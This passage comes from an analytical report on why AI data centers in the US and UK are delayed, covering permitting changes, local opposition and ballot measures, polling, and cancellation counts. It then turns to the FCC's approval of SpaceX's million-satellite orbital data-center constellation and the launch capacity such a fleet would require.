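Environmental groups object that this would let developers start building before they have a permit. The NRDC Action Fund's *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air* argues that once a company has put hundreds of millions of dollars into a half-finished site, regulators will face overwhelming pressure to approve the permit. The developer legally takes the risk, since the agency can still refuse, but the pressure would be real because a refusal would leave the county with an empty building and no tax revenue from it. Regulators would also find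 it harder to ask for a different layout or a site farther from homes.

### Other changes to the air rules

An EPA proposal of July 7, 2026, would have a larger effect on public scrutiny. Federal rules now require states to give notice and allow 30 days for comments before they approve certain minor-source permits. The proposal would let each state decide whether to do so. EPA had received more than 4,200 comments when the comment period closed in August and had not issued a final rule by October 6, according to *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026).

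Dropping the comment period might save a developer a month or two, including the time the agency spends replying, which is little compared with a wait of several years for turbines or a pipeline. Residents could lose more than the developer would gain, because the notice may be the first they hear of a gas plant next door. In a state that ended the requirement, a developer who stayed just below the major-source threshold would avoid both the stricter controls and the hearing.

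EPA also said in July guidance that its Acid Rain Program generally doesn't cover power plants with no connection to the public grid. The program limits sulfur and nitrogen pollution, and new plants it covers must apply for a permit at least 24 months before they start up. An exemption could help a developer who plans to start generators within two years. But the plant still needs its New Source Review permit, and it could lose the exemption if the site later connects to the grid.

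EPA may go further and treat some temporary turbines as mobile equipment, which would make them easier to permit. A January 2026 rule contains an exclusion that would take effect if the agency adopted separate standards for portable turbines. John Walke of the environmental group NRDC told Harder that senior EPA officials had described a hasty effort to write those standards. The change would favor companies such as xAI, which has turbines at Southaven that are the subject of a lawsuit over whether such turbines count as mobile equipment.

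EPA says its changes speed up permits without weakening environmental protection. Michael Gerrard, who founded Columbia University's center for climate law, told Harder that President Trump was attempting "a wholesale bypass of environmental law." Most of the changes leave emission limits as they are, but those limits protect people only if regulators apply the right ones to a plant, and public comments are one way to catch mistakes.

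### The 2025 executive order and federal land

Governments have also tried to speed up approvals other than those under the air rules. Nobody appears to have published evidence that any of these measures has yet helped a large data center open sooner, partly because most are too new.

President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 MW, along with the power plants, lines and equipment that serve them. A project generally qualifies if it adds more than 100 MW of demand or its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order told agencies to:

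- exempt more kinds of projects from detailed environmental review, and presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a review;
- put projects on a public dashboard with a timetable for each federal decision;
- consult once about endangered species for ten years of common construction work, instead of separately for each site;
- consider a new general permit for data centers that affect wetlands or rivers;
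- offer federal land, including old industrial sites and military bases.

The order cannot make a county rezone farmland or a utility deliver a transformer. Its exemptions from review do little for a project on private land that already needed no federal review. The law firm Pillsbury noted that many of the provisions would need further rules from federal agencies before they worked. The order is likely to help most with gas pipelines, large power lines and sites that contain wetlands.

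Federal land offers a bigger advantage, because county zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), officials want to use it partly to overcome local opposition. But leasing federal land is a federal decision, so it can trigger the environmental review that a private site would avoid.

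A year after the order, the Energy Department was still working on leases at sites it already owned. It asked for proposals at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025, but by August 2026 it was turning them all down to concentrate on leases at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky (Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). A spokesman gave no reason beyond the department's wish to focus its resources and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the government chose the contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a lease for a data center with 2 GW of its own generation (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026).

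### State laws that override or speed up local approval

States can override local zoning, which the federal order can't do, because counties and cities get their zoning powers from the state. West Virginia went furthest with House Bill 2014, which its governor signed in April 2025. The law stops counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centers that the state has certified. This can remove a step that often takes up to a year, but it also removes the vote that residents can influence most.

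A milder 2024 law in Pennsylvania lets applicants for some environmental permits pay for a qualified outside expert to review their applications, while the state keeps the final decision. This should help when an agency has too few staff, and it does not change local zoning.

### Britain's national route

Until January 2026, local councils decided applications for even the largest data centers in England. Several developers appealed after councils refused permission, and ministers took over the appeals, according to the law firm CMS. Since January 8, developers have been able to ask ministers to treat a project as nationally significant. If ministers agree, the national Planning Inspectorate examines the application and a minister decides. The route is optional, according to TLT's *Data centres can be NSIPs after a record DCO year*.

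Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK* describes an examination of about six months and a decision within another three. Those figures leave out the several months inspectors need beforehand to accept the application and register objectors, and the three months they have after the examination to write their recommendation. A more realistic estimate from submission to decision is 15 to 18 months, and preparing the application can easily take another year.

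A council that supports the project may decide faster than that. Its official target is 13 weeks, or 16 with an environmental assessment, though large applications often overrun. The national route makes more sense for a developer who expects the council to refuse or who also wants to build a power plant. Gas plants above 50 MW already need national consent, and Browne Jacobson's *Data centres and on site energy generation* attributes delays to splitting projects between the two systems. A developer can now apply for the data center and the power plant together.

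Ministers have begun to accept data center projects to decide themselves, in place of local councils. They accepted a campus at Dartford, east of London, on July 1, and another near King's Lynn in Norfolk on December 2, about seven weeks after the developer asked. Acceptance determines only who will judge a project, and neither campus is likely to have consent before 2028. Ministers will also decide on a £9.5 billion data center at Stewartby in Bedfordshire, despite fears for local wildlife (Hutchinson (2026), in *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council*).

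The policy for judging such projects is still a draft, which the government published on October 28 and is consulting on until January 8, 2027. It sets the threshold for national significance at 100 MW of computing equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026). It also contains a presumption in favor of consent. A committee of MPs was due to take its first evidence on December 7 and was expected to ask about that presumption and public confidence in planning (UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026)). Residents can still object under the national route, but the person who decides is harder for them to vote out than a local councillor.

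English councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centers, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The government has also named five AI Growth Zones, each able to support more than 500 MW, where it promises faster grid connections. These zones could shorten a project more than planning reform alone because they also address the grid connection. The October covenant would let "exceptionally strategic" data centers run gas turbines or other on-site generators while they wait for the grid.

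Scotland has its own planning system, and in September 2026 its government began to require a full environmental assessment for every new data center above 50 MW (Scottish Government, *Direction for new data centres*, 2026). An assessment can add up to a year to the preparation because wildlife surveys may have to wait for the right season. A developer facing a five-year wait for a grid connection can do this work during the wait, but one that has ordered generators instead may open later because of it.

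## How local opposition stops or moves projects

Elected board members can refuse to rezone a farm for a data center because their voters oppose it, and a great many voters opposed data centers in 2026. Opponents also began to act before developers applied, by putting bans on the ballot and voting out officials who had supported data centers. Advocates of orbital computing cite this opposition as a reason to put data centers in orbit. It supports their case only if developers who lose a site could find another on the ground no faster than they could put the same computing capacity into orbit.

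### What residents object to

The most common complaints are about utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space, according to *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* by Data Center Watch, a research project run by the company 10a Labs. In a Gallup poll described by Fortune (2026), people most often mentioned water, energy use and electricity prices.

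Residents have some good evidence that data centers raise electric bills. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which analyzed 130 transmission projects from 2024 whose only purpose was to connect data centers in seven PJM states. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95 percent of that went into general charges that all customers pay. Individual bills are weaker evidence. At an event in Oneonta, New York, one resident compared a bill of about $250 in October 2025 with one of $529 in July 2026. The weather explains part of that difference, but figures like these can still persuade people at a public meeting.

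Water matters because many data centers cool their servers by evaporating it. Sealed cooling systems lose much less water but usually need more electricity. The constant noise comes mostly from cooling fans and chillers. Where a data center has its own power plant, as in Southaven, the generators add to the noise and pollute the air. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of the national movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged xAI, and reports that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color.

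Tax breaks for data centers anger even people who live far from a site. Many states exempt servers from sales tax, and servers may cost more than everything else in an AI data center combined. NationofChange cites estimates that these exemptions cost Georgia $2.5 billion in a single year, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion. In Oregon, nearly 75 percent of voters oppose tax breaks for data centers, according to VanderHart (2026).

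Bills may not be the main reason for opposition, however. The Harvard Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports polling in which many Americans cared more about how a data center would change life in their community than about electricity prices. Even a company that pays more for its electricity can do little for people who moved to the country to live among fields.

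### How objections become delays

At a rezoning hearing, opponents can persuade the board to refuse, ask for another study or postpone the vote. If the board approves the project, neighbors can sue. In December 2023, Prince William County, Virginia, approved the Digital Gateway, one of the largest data-center projects ever proposed. A judge voided the rezoning in 2025 because the county hadn't given proper notice of the hearing. The county cancelled the project in April 2026, according to devtake's *Virginia turned on data centers*.

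Developers also sue, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that they are already winning some cases. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began within weeks of a local vote against it, according to Fortune (2026). The township board had refused to rezone the land but settled after the developer sued.

Voters can also decide directly, using an initiative to propose a new policy or a referendum to veto a law that officials have already passed. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents collected enough signatures to seek a referendum on an ordinance that opened 2,600 acres to data centers. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that a proposed ban in Monterey Park, California, discouraged data-center construction there even before anyone voted on it.

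A moratorium is a legal pause, usually for a fixed period, on approving or building data centers. It gives officials time to write rules. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), governments increasingly adopt moratoria before any developer has proposed a project. The policy appeals to both parties. Caltech lists moratoria in heavily Democratic urban counties, such as DeKalb County, Georgia, and in heavily Republican rural ones, such as Starke County, Indiana.

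Finally, opponents can vote out the officials who supported a project. On November 3, voters in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a Meta data center of up to 1.4 GW (Herrera, 2026, *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem*). A recall doesn't cancel an approval, but officials in other towns will have noticed it.

Like slow permits, delays from local opposition matter little while a project is waiting years for a grid connection, but a six-month moratorium can set the project back the full six months if the developer already has generators on order.

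### The ballot measures of 2026

The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures about data centers on November 3. Voters favored limits in 40 of them, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeating 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The table follows the breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Measure | Number | Where | Non-binding? |
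|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | **27** | | |
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | No |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | No |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | No |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | No |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | No |
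| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | No |
| Statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Yes |
| **Defeated** | **13** | | |
| Statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Yes |
| Rezoning from residential to industrial | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | No |
| Adding data centers to the approved uses of a tract of land | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | No |
| Terms for negotiating with the developer EdgeConneX | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | No |

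Nine of the 40 results were only statements of opinion. Mahoney writes that in every town but one, voters banned data centers or halted all the planned ones, which overstates what the Illinois and New Jersey votes could do. Many of the binding measures were preventive, so they removed possible sites but didn't stop a planned project. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that some Ohio towns were rejecting an existing project, while others acted because they had seen what happened to their neighbors.

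The margins were often large. Ruddock lists several Ohio measures that passed with more than 70 percent of the vote, and Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures rejected data centers. Turnout in a national election was high, so these results reflect the views of many more people than the few dozen who go to hearings.

Voters had favored limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year. The first was on April 7 in Port Washington, Wisconsin (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026). The measure there requires voter approval for any large tax increment district, which uses the future growth in a development's property taxes to pay for its roads and pipes. The measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371 (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, 2026). Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted in June on a permanent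 ban, the first in California (Baustin, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, 2026).

The exception on November 3 was Harwood, North Dakota, where Applied Digital is building a large data center. Voters there rejected a new review process for big projects by 325 to 105 (Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026)). The process would have included an independent technical review and at least one public hearing, but would not have applied to the Applied Digital project. The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to calling the result a referendum on data centers. Residents who supported the measure blame its defeat on the campaign against it (Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026)).

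The industry won more clearly in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters on December 1 approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that Serverfarm is already building (Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city council had approved the bonds in July, but opponents forced two referenda by collecting 425 signatures for each. The votes were about financing and did not directly decide whether the data center would be built, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Companies normally repay such bonds themselves, so the town was not taking on $55 billion of debt.

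With Clarksville included, voters have favored limits in 46 of 49 measures this year. Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on December 15 on a ban covering data centers that need 25 MW or more. More than 700 residents signed the petition for the Mandan vote after Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion project there, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026).

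### What the polls asked

Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, has the most useful series of polls because it keeps asking registered voters the same question, whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43 percent were in support and 42 percent opposed. Opposition rose to 51 percent in February 2026, about 70 percent in May and 75 percent in August, then fell to 71 percent in the latest poll, in October. The August 2026 poll had a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the fall is probably real, but it is small compared with the rise.

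Other pollsters, using different wording, have also found majorities opposed. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults how they felt about a new AI data center "in your local area," and 65 percent were opposed. Gallup (2026) found 71 percent opposed in March, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear plant in their area. A Rasmussen Reports poll published three weeks after the election found that 57 percent would oppose one (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

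Opposition is lower in Politico's *Poll* (2026), which asked about data centers within three miles of people's homes. Half of respondents opposed them in October, up from 28 percent in January. The gap may be partly because "near where you live" makes people imagine something closer than three miles. But opposition rose sharply under both wordings, so the trend doesn't depend on the wording.

Few of the people polled claim to know a lot about data centers, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). Fortune reports that about 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one, but only 8 percent are sure that they live near one. Many people evidently do not notice the data centers near them, although the older ones are much smaller than an AI campus.

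The growing opposition also seems to be directed more at the buildings than at AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, to 61 percent, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country stayed at about 39 percent. This is mildly encouraging for the orbital companies, since people who oppose a data center near them may not object to one in orbit.

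### What supporters and companies offer

Supporters argue that data centers bring growth and tax revenue to regions that have had little of either (Fortune, 2025). President Trump has said that communities that refuse them "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). Data centers can pay substantial property tax because their equipment is expensive, and they add no students to local schools. Construction also employs many people for a year or two, though a finished data center needs few staff for its size.

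Virginia has had these benefits longer than any other state, yet support for new data centers there fell from 69 percent to 35 percent in three years, according to a Washington Post-Schar School poll cited in Development Docket (2026). Development Docket also credits data centers with a 30 percent reduction in property tax in Loudoun County, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world.

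Companies have responded mainly with promises about electricity costs. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the full cost of powering its data centers and to stop asking for local property-tax breaks. In March it and other large AI companies pledged at the White House to pay for the power supply they need. Heatmap's measure of opposition still rose by more than 20 points between February and August. People may not have heard of the pledges or may not believe them, and a promise about bills doesn't help with noise or lost farmland. A bill that Representative Josh Riley of New York introduced in August would turn such promises into a legal duty.

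Political spending has not worked well either. Ruddock reports that a network linked to the political group Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on the 2026 races and achieved little.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch publishes the most widely quoted figures. It counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026 (Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026)), compared with 48 projects worth $156 billion in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups more than doubled that quarter, to 833 in 49 states. For the second quarter, the latest available, it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

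Data Center Watch calculates its dollar totals by adding up the publicly disclosed values of projects that ran into local opposition, moratoria or lawsuits (Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*). A $10 billion campus delayed by six months therefore adds as much to the total as one its developer abandons, and a cancelled project with no published price adds nothing. Its first report, which covered about two years, found $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed. Uko's headline figure of $68 billion of projects "blocked" by opponents in the second quarter also includes delays.

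Heatmap, which counts only cancellations, found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to the Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The 25 projects would have needed at least 4.7 GW, an average of about 190 MW each. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) compares this with a forecast that American data centers will need 106 GW by 2035. The losses look small in this comparison, which sets one year of cancellations against the total demand expected a decade later.

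The projects canceled in 2025 equal more than a quarter of one year's forecast growth in data-center capacity. Berkeley Lab forecasts that the grid capacity data centers reserve will grow from about 44 GW in 2024 to 148 GW in 2030, or roughly 17 GW a year. Fortune reports more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. If that pace continued and the projects were the same size as those canceled in 2025, opponents would stop about 15 GW a year, nearly as much as the forecast growth.

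Developers propose far more data centers than they mean to build, and Texas alone had requests for over 200 GW by the end of 2025. Cancellations therefore overstate the effect of local opposition, since many of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway for lack of money, customers or power. The record so far also suggests that the industry can absorb the losses. Although cancellations quadrupled in 2025, developers added more data-center capacity that year than in any earlier one, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SpaceX alone had 3.6 GW of data centers under construction in 2026, about three-quarters of the capacity cancelled nationwide in 2025 because of local opposition.

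Local opposition is only one cause of late openings. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 to open late, and blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition (Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*). In February, up to 11 GW of the projects' combined 16 GW showed no sign of construction, though data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build.

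### Where blocked projects go

A developer who loses a site may give up, wait or build somewhere else. Only giving up permanently reduces the supply of computing, and even then a competitor may build for the same customers. Most of the evidence on relocation comes from individual cases, but they show how projects move.

In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. Three months later, the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved 15 more data centers on land where Microsoft was already building. The new buildings may not directly replace the Caledonia project, but Microsoft could expand without leaving the county. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council voted in August 2025 against annexing the site of a planned data center. The developer kept the site and switched to a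 cooling system that doesn't depend on the city's water.

Large companies plan for such setbacks. According to Herrera, Oracle told investors in September that it doesn't assume every project will arrive on time and has backup options. Its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said "all of our eggs are not in a single basket," since the company has projects across the United States and abroad. Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro Group told Herrera that he expects progress to continue overall but that companies may shift projects in response to opposition.

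Some of the movement between states probably has more to do with electricity supply than with local opposition. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* forecasts that Texas will pass Virginia by 2030 to become the world's largest data-center market, because older hubs are running into physical limits. Texas offers faster access to power and cheap gas, so it would attract developers even if Virginians welcomed them. Evidence that opposition has pushed American projects abroad is weaker still. Britain has no local ballot measures of this kind, and ministers can approve a project that a council has refused, but long waits for power make it an unlikely destination.

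Moving a project after a local refusal can delay it by a year or less. A project with on-site power might need 12 months for rezoning and 18 for construction. If the board refuses in month 12 and the developer starts again in another county with the same timetable, the data center opens in month 42 instead of month 30. If rezoning in the second county takes only three months, it opens in month 33. A developer who pursued both sites from the start loses no time, only the money spent on the first site. Gas engines that arrive in containers can go to the new site, but a place in a grid queue usually can't. A developer who depends on the grid could therefore lose several years by moving to an area with a longer queue, or save several by moving to one with spare capacity.

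Developers still have many alternative sites, and a project needs only one willing community with power nearby. Heatmap counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers by August, which is less than 2 percent of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. Their share of the good sites is surely higher, because communities tend to act where developers want to build, and a county's rules can cover a lot of land.

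### Whether whole states will close

A statewide moratorium would rule out far more sites than a town's. Data Center Watch reports that legislators from both parties introduced moratorium proposals in 14 states in the first quarter of 2026, and that Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. New Hampshire's proposal would stop construction for one year, Oklahoma's until November 2029 and Vermont's until July 2030. Georgia's would bar cities and counties from issuing permits for new data centers until March 2027.

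New York went furthest in practice. Its legislature passed a data-center bill in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order on July 14 that pauses state environmental permits for up to a year while officials study the effects. Applications already complete can still go ahead. The effect on AI computing is probably small, since developers were building most of their large campuses elsewhere.

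The November elections could bring pauses to states that matter more. Governors-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia and Hannah Pingree of Maine have called for a pause in data-center construction, according to Ruddock. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's main electric utility. The commission can't ban data centers, but it can influence how soon they get power and how much they pay for it.

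Texas matters most because so many developers who can't get power elsewhere are looking there. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium until lawmakers pass protections for residents. The legislature meets in January, about when she takes office, so such a pause might last only a few months if lawmakers agree quickly. They may not, since Democrats won the state House and Republicans kept the Senate. To impose a moratorium, she would need either a new law or a way to hold back state permits, as Hochul did.

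A long pause on new data centers in Texas would strengthen the case for orbit more than all 40 November votes together. It would block them in the state where on-site power is easiest to build and push developers to compete for sites and equipment elsewhere. A law that made data centers pay for their own power and water would have much less effect, because AI companies can afford both. Local bans are harder to pass in Texas than in Ohio, because most Texas counties would first need the legislature to give them zoning power.

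## Whether deploying in orbit is getting easier

Tighter rules on the ground would help the orbital companies only if they could put computing into orbit quickly and in large amounts. Permission has become easier to get. SpaceX obtained a US license for up to a million data-center satellites in under ten months. Launch capacity is much further behind. Starship, the rocket the largest plans depend on, had reached orbit only twice by the end of November 2026.

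### What the FCC decides and how long it takes

An American company needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to operate satellites because satellites communicate with the ground by radio. The FCC assigns frequencies so that operators don't interfere with one another, and it sets deadlines so that nobody holds frequencies for years without using them. It also reviews how an operator will avoid collisions and dispose of dead satellites.

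SpaceX applied to the FCC in January 2026 for approval of its orbital data centers. It called the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization," meaning one that can use all of the Sun's power, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The agency opened its review on February 4 and accepted public comments until March 6. SpaceX responded to its critics ten days after that deadline in *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The FCC approved the application on November 25, after a little under ten months, according to TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network*.

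A county can easily take that long to rezone one farm. If each satellite had 120 kW, the full fleet would have 120 GW, about two and a half times what all the world's data centers drew in 2024.

Later applicants may wait less. In July the FCC adopted "bright-line criteria" for applications it will presume to be in the public interest, and it now looks more closely only in exceptional circumstances, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The same reform requires operators to share their satellites' location data.

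At least three American companies besides SpaceX have applied to the FCC for orbital data centers. Cowboy Space, a startup formerly called Aetherflux, wants up to 20,000 satellites, according to Kratos, which sells satellite ground systems. Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the FCC had so far approved only SpaceX's application.

| Applicant | Satellites requested | Status in early December 2026 |
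|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | Up to 1,000,000 | Approved November 25 |
| Starcloud | About 88,000 | Pending |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | Up to 51,600 | Pending |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | Up to 20,000 | Pending |

### What SpaceX's license allows

The FCC authorized SpaceX's million-satellite constellation, but the license lets the company use the radio frequencies only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX plans to move its data by laser through its Starlink internet satellites. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' signals and must immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

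SpaceX has permission for a million satellites, but it needs another approval before it can launch most of them. *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the FCC accepted the company's plan for dead satellites only below 600 km. Four of the six altitude bands that SpaceX requested start at 686 km or higher, and the company must get its license modified before it launches anything into them. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites in those higher bands.

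SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 25, 2033, then 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. The first deadline is very easy to meet, but if SpaceX took all seven years to meet it, it would have two years to launch about nine times as many satellites as it has in orbit today. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* puts the current number at more than 11,000.

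The FCC asked for no bond, so SpaceX loses little if it never builds the fleet. Ofgem, by contrast, proposes to charge British data centers a deposit of at least £237,500 per megawatt to deter speculators, which would come to £28.5 billion for a 120 GW fleet. The FCC has less reason to worry about speculation, because a company with only unprotected backup frequencies doesn't keep many others from using them. But an approval that costs so little is weak evidence that SpaceX will launch a million satellites, just as a long grid queue is weak evidence of future demand.

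### Objections over debris, astronomy and the atmosphere

Amazon's satellite internet business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned against the license, but the FCC denied their petitions. Their objections covered interference, crowded orbits, debris and pollution. Amazon and Viasat compete with SpaceX to sell satellite internet, so they have a commercial reason to slow SpaceX down. Canales, one of the license's sharpest critics, used to work at Viasat.

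The debris problem gets worse with height. At 500 km, air drag brings a dead satellite down within several years, but at 1,000 km it can stay up for a century or more. The FCC normally requires satellites in these orbits to burn up in the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX asked to move some of its higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, and the FCC postponed its decision on that request.

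Another objection is that disposing of satellites by burning them up could pollute the atmosphere. If a million satellites each lasted five years, about 550 would reenter every day. The Secure World Foundation, which studies the safe use of space, asked the FCC to assess how so many launches and reentries would affect the atmosphere. Parking dead satellites in high orbits would reduce that pollution but leave more objects that could collide.

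Astronomers object because the satellites are large as well as numerous. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 meters, about the length of a jumbo jet. Satellites in higher orbits stay in sunlight for more of the night, so they would spoil more hours of observation. GeekRadar adds that the satellites' heat could interfere with infrared telescopes. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval.

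The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to Marcia Smith. The society argues that the FCC should consider them because no other licensing agency can. The complaint is reasonable, but the lack of review makes deployment faster. The FCC licensed a million satellites without any environmental review, while a gas plant in Mississippi needs an air permit and a public hearing.

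The FCC's Space Bureau issued the license, so opponents can still ask the full commission to review it, normally within 30 days, and then go to court. SpaceX can keep working in the meantime. Udinmwen (2026), in *Environmental politics could reshape the future of orbital data centers*, reported in July that environmental groups were pressing federal regulators to halt approvals for more than a million satellites. The groups include Earthjustice, which is also fighting xAI's turbines in Southaven. Their chances don't look good, since a federal appeals court in 2024 upheld the FCC's decision to license thousands of Starlink satellites without an environmental review.

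### The approvals that remain on the ground

Rockets still need launch sites, which have people and wildlife nearby and limits on annual launches. SpaceX may launch Starship up to 25 times a year from Starbase in Texas, 44 times from pad LC-39A at Kennedy Space Center in Florida and 76 times from a pad at neighboring Cape Canaveral. Canales also puts the total that regulators have approved or cleared at about 145 launches a year.

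The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared LC-39A for Starship in early 2026, around the time the FCC accepted SpaceX's application (KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing*). The environmental review began in 2024 and took about twice as long as the FCC license. NASA built the pad for the Apollo program, on federal land used for rocket launches since the 1960s. Reviewing a new site on an empty coast would probably take longer and meet more opposition.

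An orbital company also needs land, permits and grid connections for its satellite and rocket factories. These factories are much easier to place than data centers, because one that uses 50 MW can build satellites with many times that capacity every year, and few towns object to a factory as they do to an AI campus. Ground stations need land, fiber-optic cables and usually a license. SpaceX already has a network of them for Starlink, but a newcomer would have to build its own or pay for access.

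### What has flown and what companies have planned

Starcloud-1 has been in orbit since November 2025, and Google launched a test satellite around October 1, 2026. Google's two Suncatcher prototypes and Starcloud-2 should follow in 2027, and SpaceX plans a test by 2028. Google plans another launch in early 2029 on New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket.

These missions can show that chips survive in orbit and that radiators work, but they add almost no computing capacity. It would take 12,500 satellites like the 8 kW Starcloud-2 to match one 100 MW campus.

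SpaceX's planned satellite, the AI1, is much larger. Published figures for its power are 120 and 150 kilowatts. Both could be right if the higher figure is the total or peak power and the lower one is what the computers receive on average. The lower figure is better for comparing satellites with a data center, because power for pumps, radios and thrusters does no computing. Even 120 kilowatts is roughly what the whole International Space Station uses.

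Matching a 100 MW campus takes about 833 satellites at 120 kilowatts each, or about 670 at 150 kilowatts. Matching 1 GW takes about 8,300 or 6,700. SpaceX has the most experience with such quantities, having put more than 11,000 satellites into orbit, nearly all of them since 2019. But those satellites weigh less than a ton each, and an AI1 will probably weigh several tons.

### How many launches that takes

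The number of launches depends mainly on how much a satellite weighs per kilowatt of computing. Johnston's figures for Starcloud-3 work out at 15 kilograms per kilowatt. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated a much higher weight from the parts that any such satellite needs. The solar panels, batteries and radiators weigh 29.4 kilograms for each kilowatt that reaches the chips, and the rest of the spacecraft brings the total to between 34 and 59 kilograms.

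Nobody has built a satellite of this kind, so either figure could be wrong. Johnston's is a design target from a company that needs light satellites, and mass production might make panels and radiators better than Turyshev assumes.

The table shows how much this matters. One column uses Johnston's figures, which expect a Starship to carry 50 three-ton satellites, or 150 tons. The other uses Turyshev's weights and 100 tons per launch, SpaceX's target for the current version of the rocket.

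| | Johnston's figures | Turyshev's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Launches for 100 MW | 10 | 34–59 |
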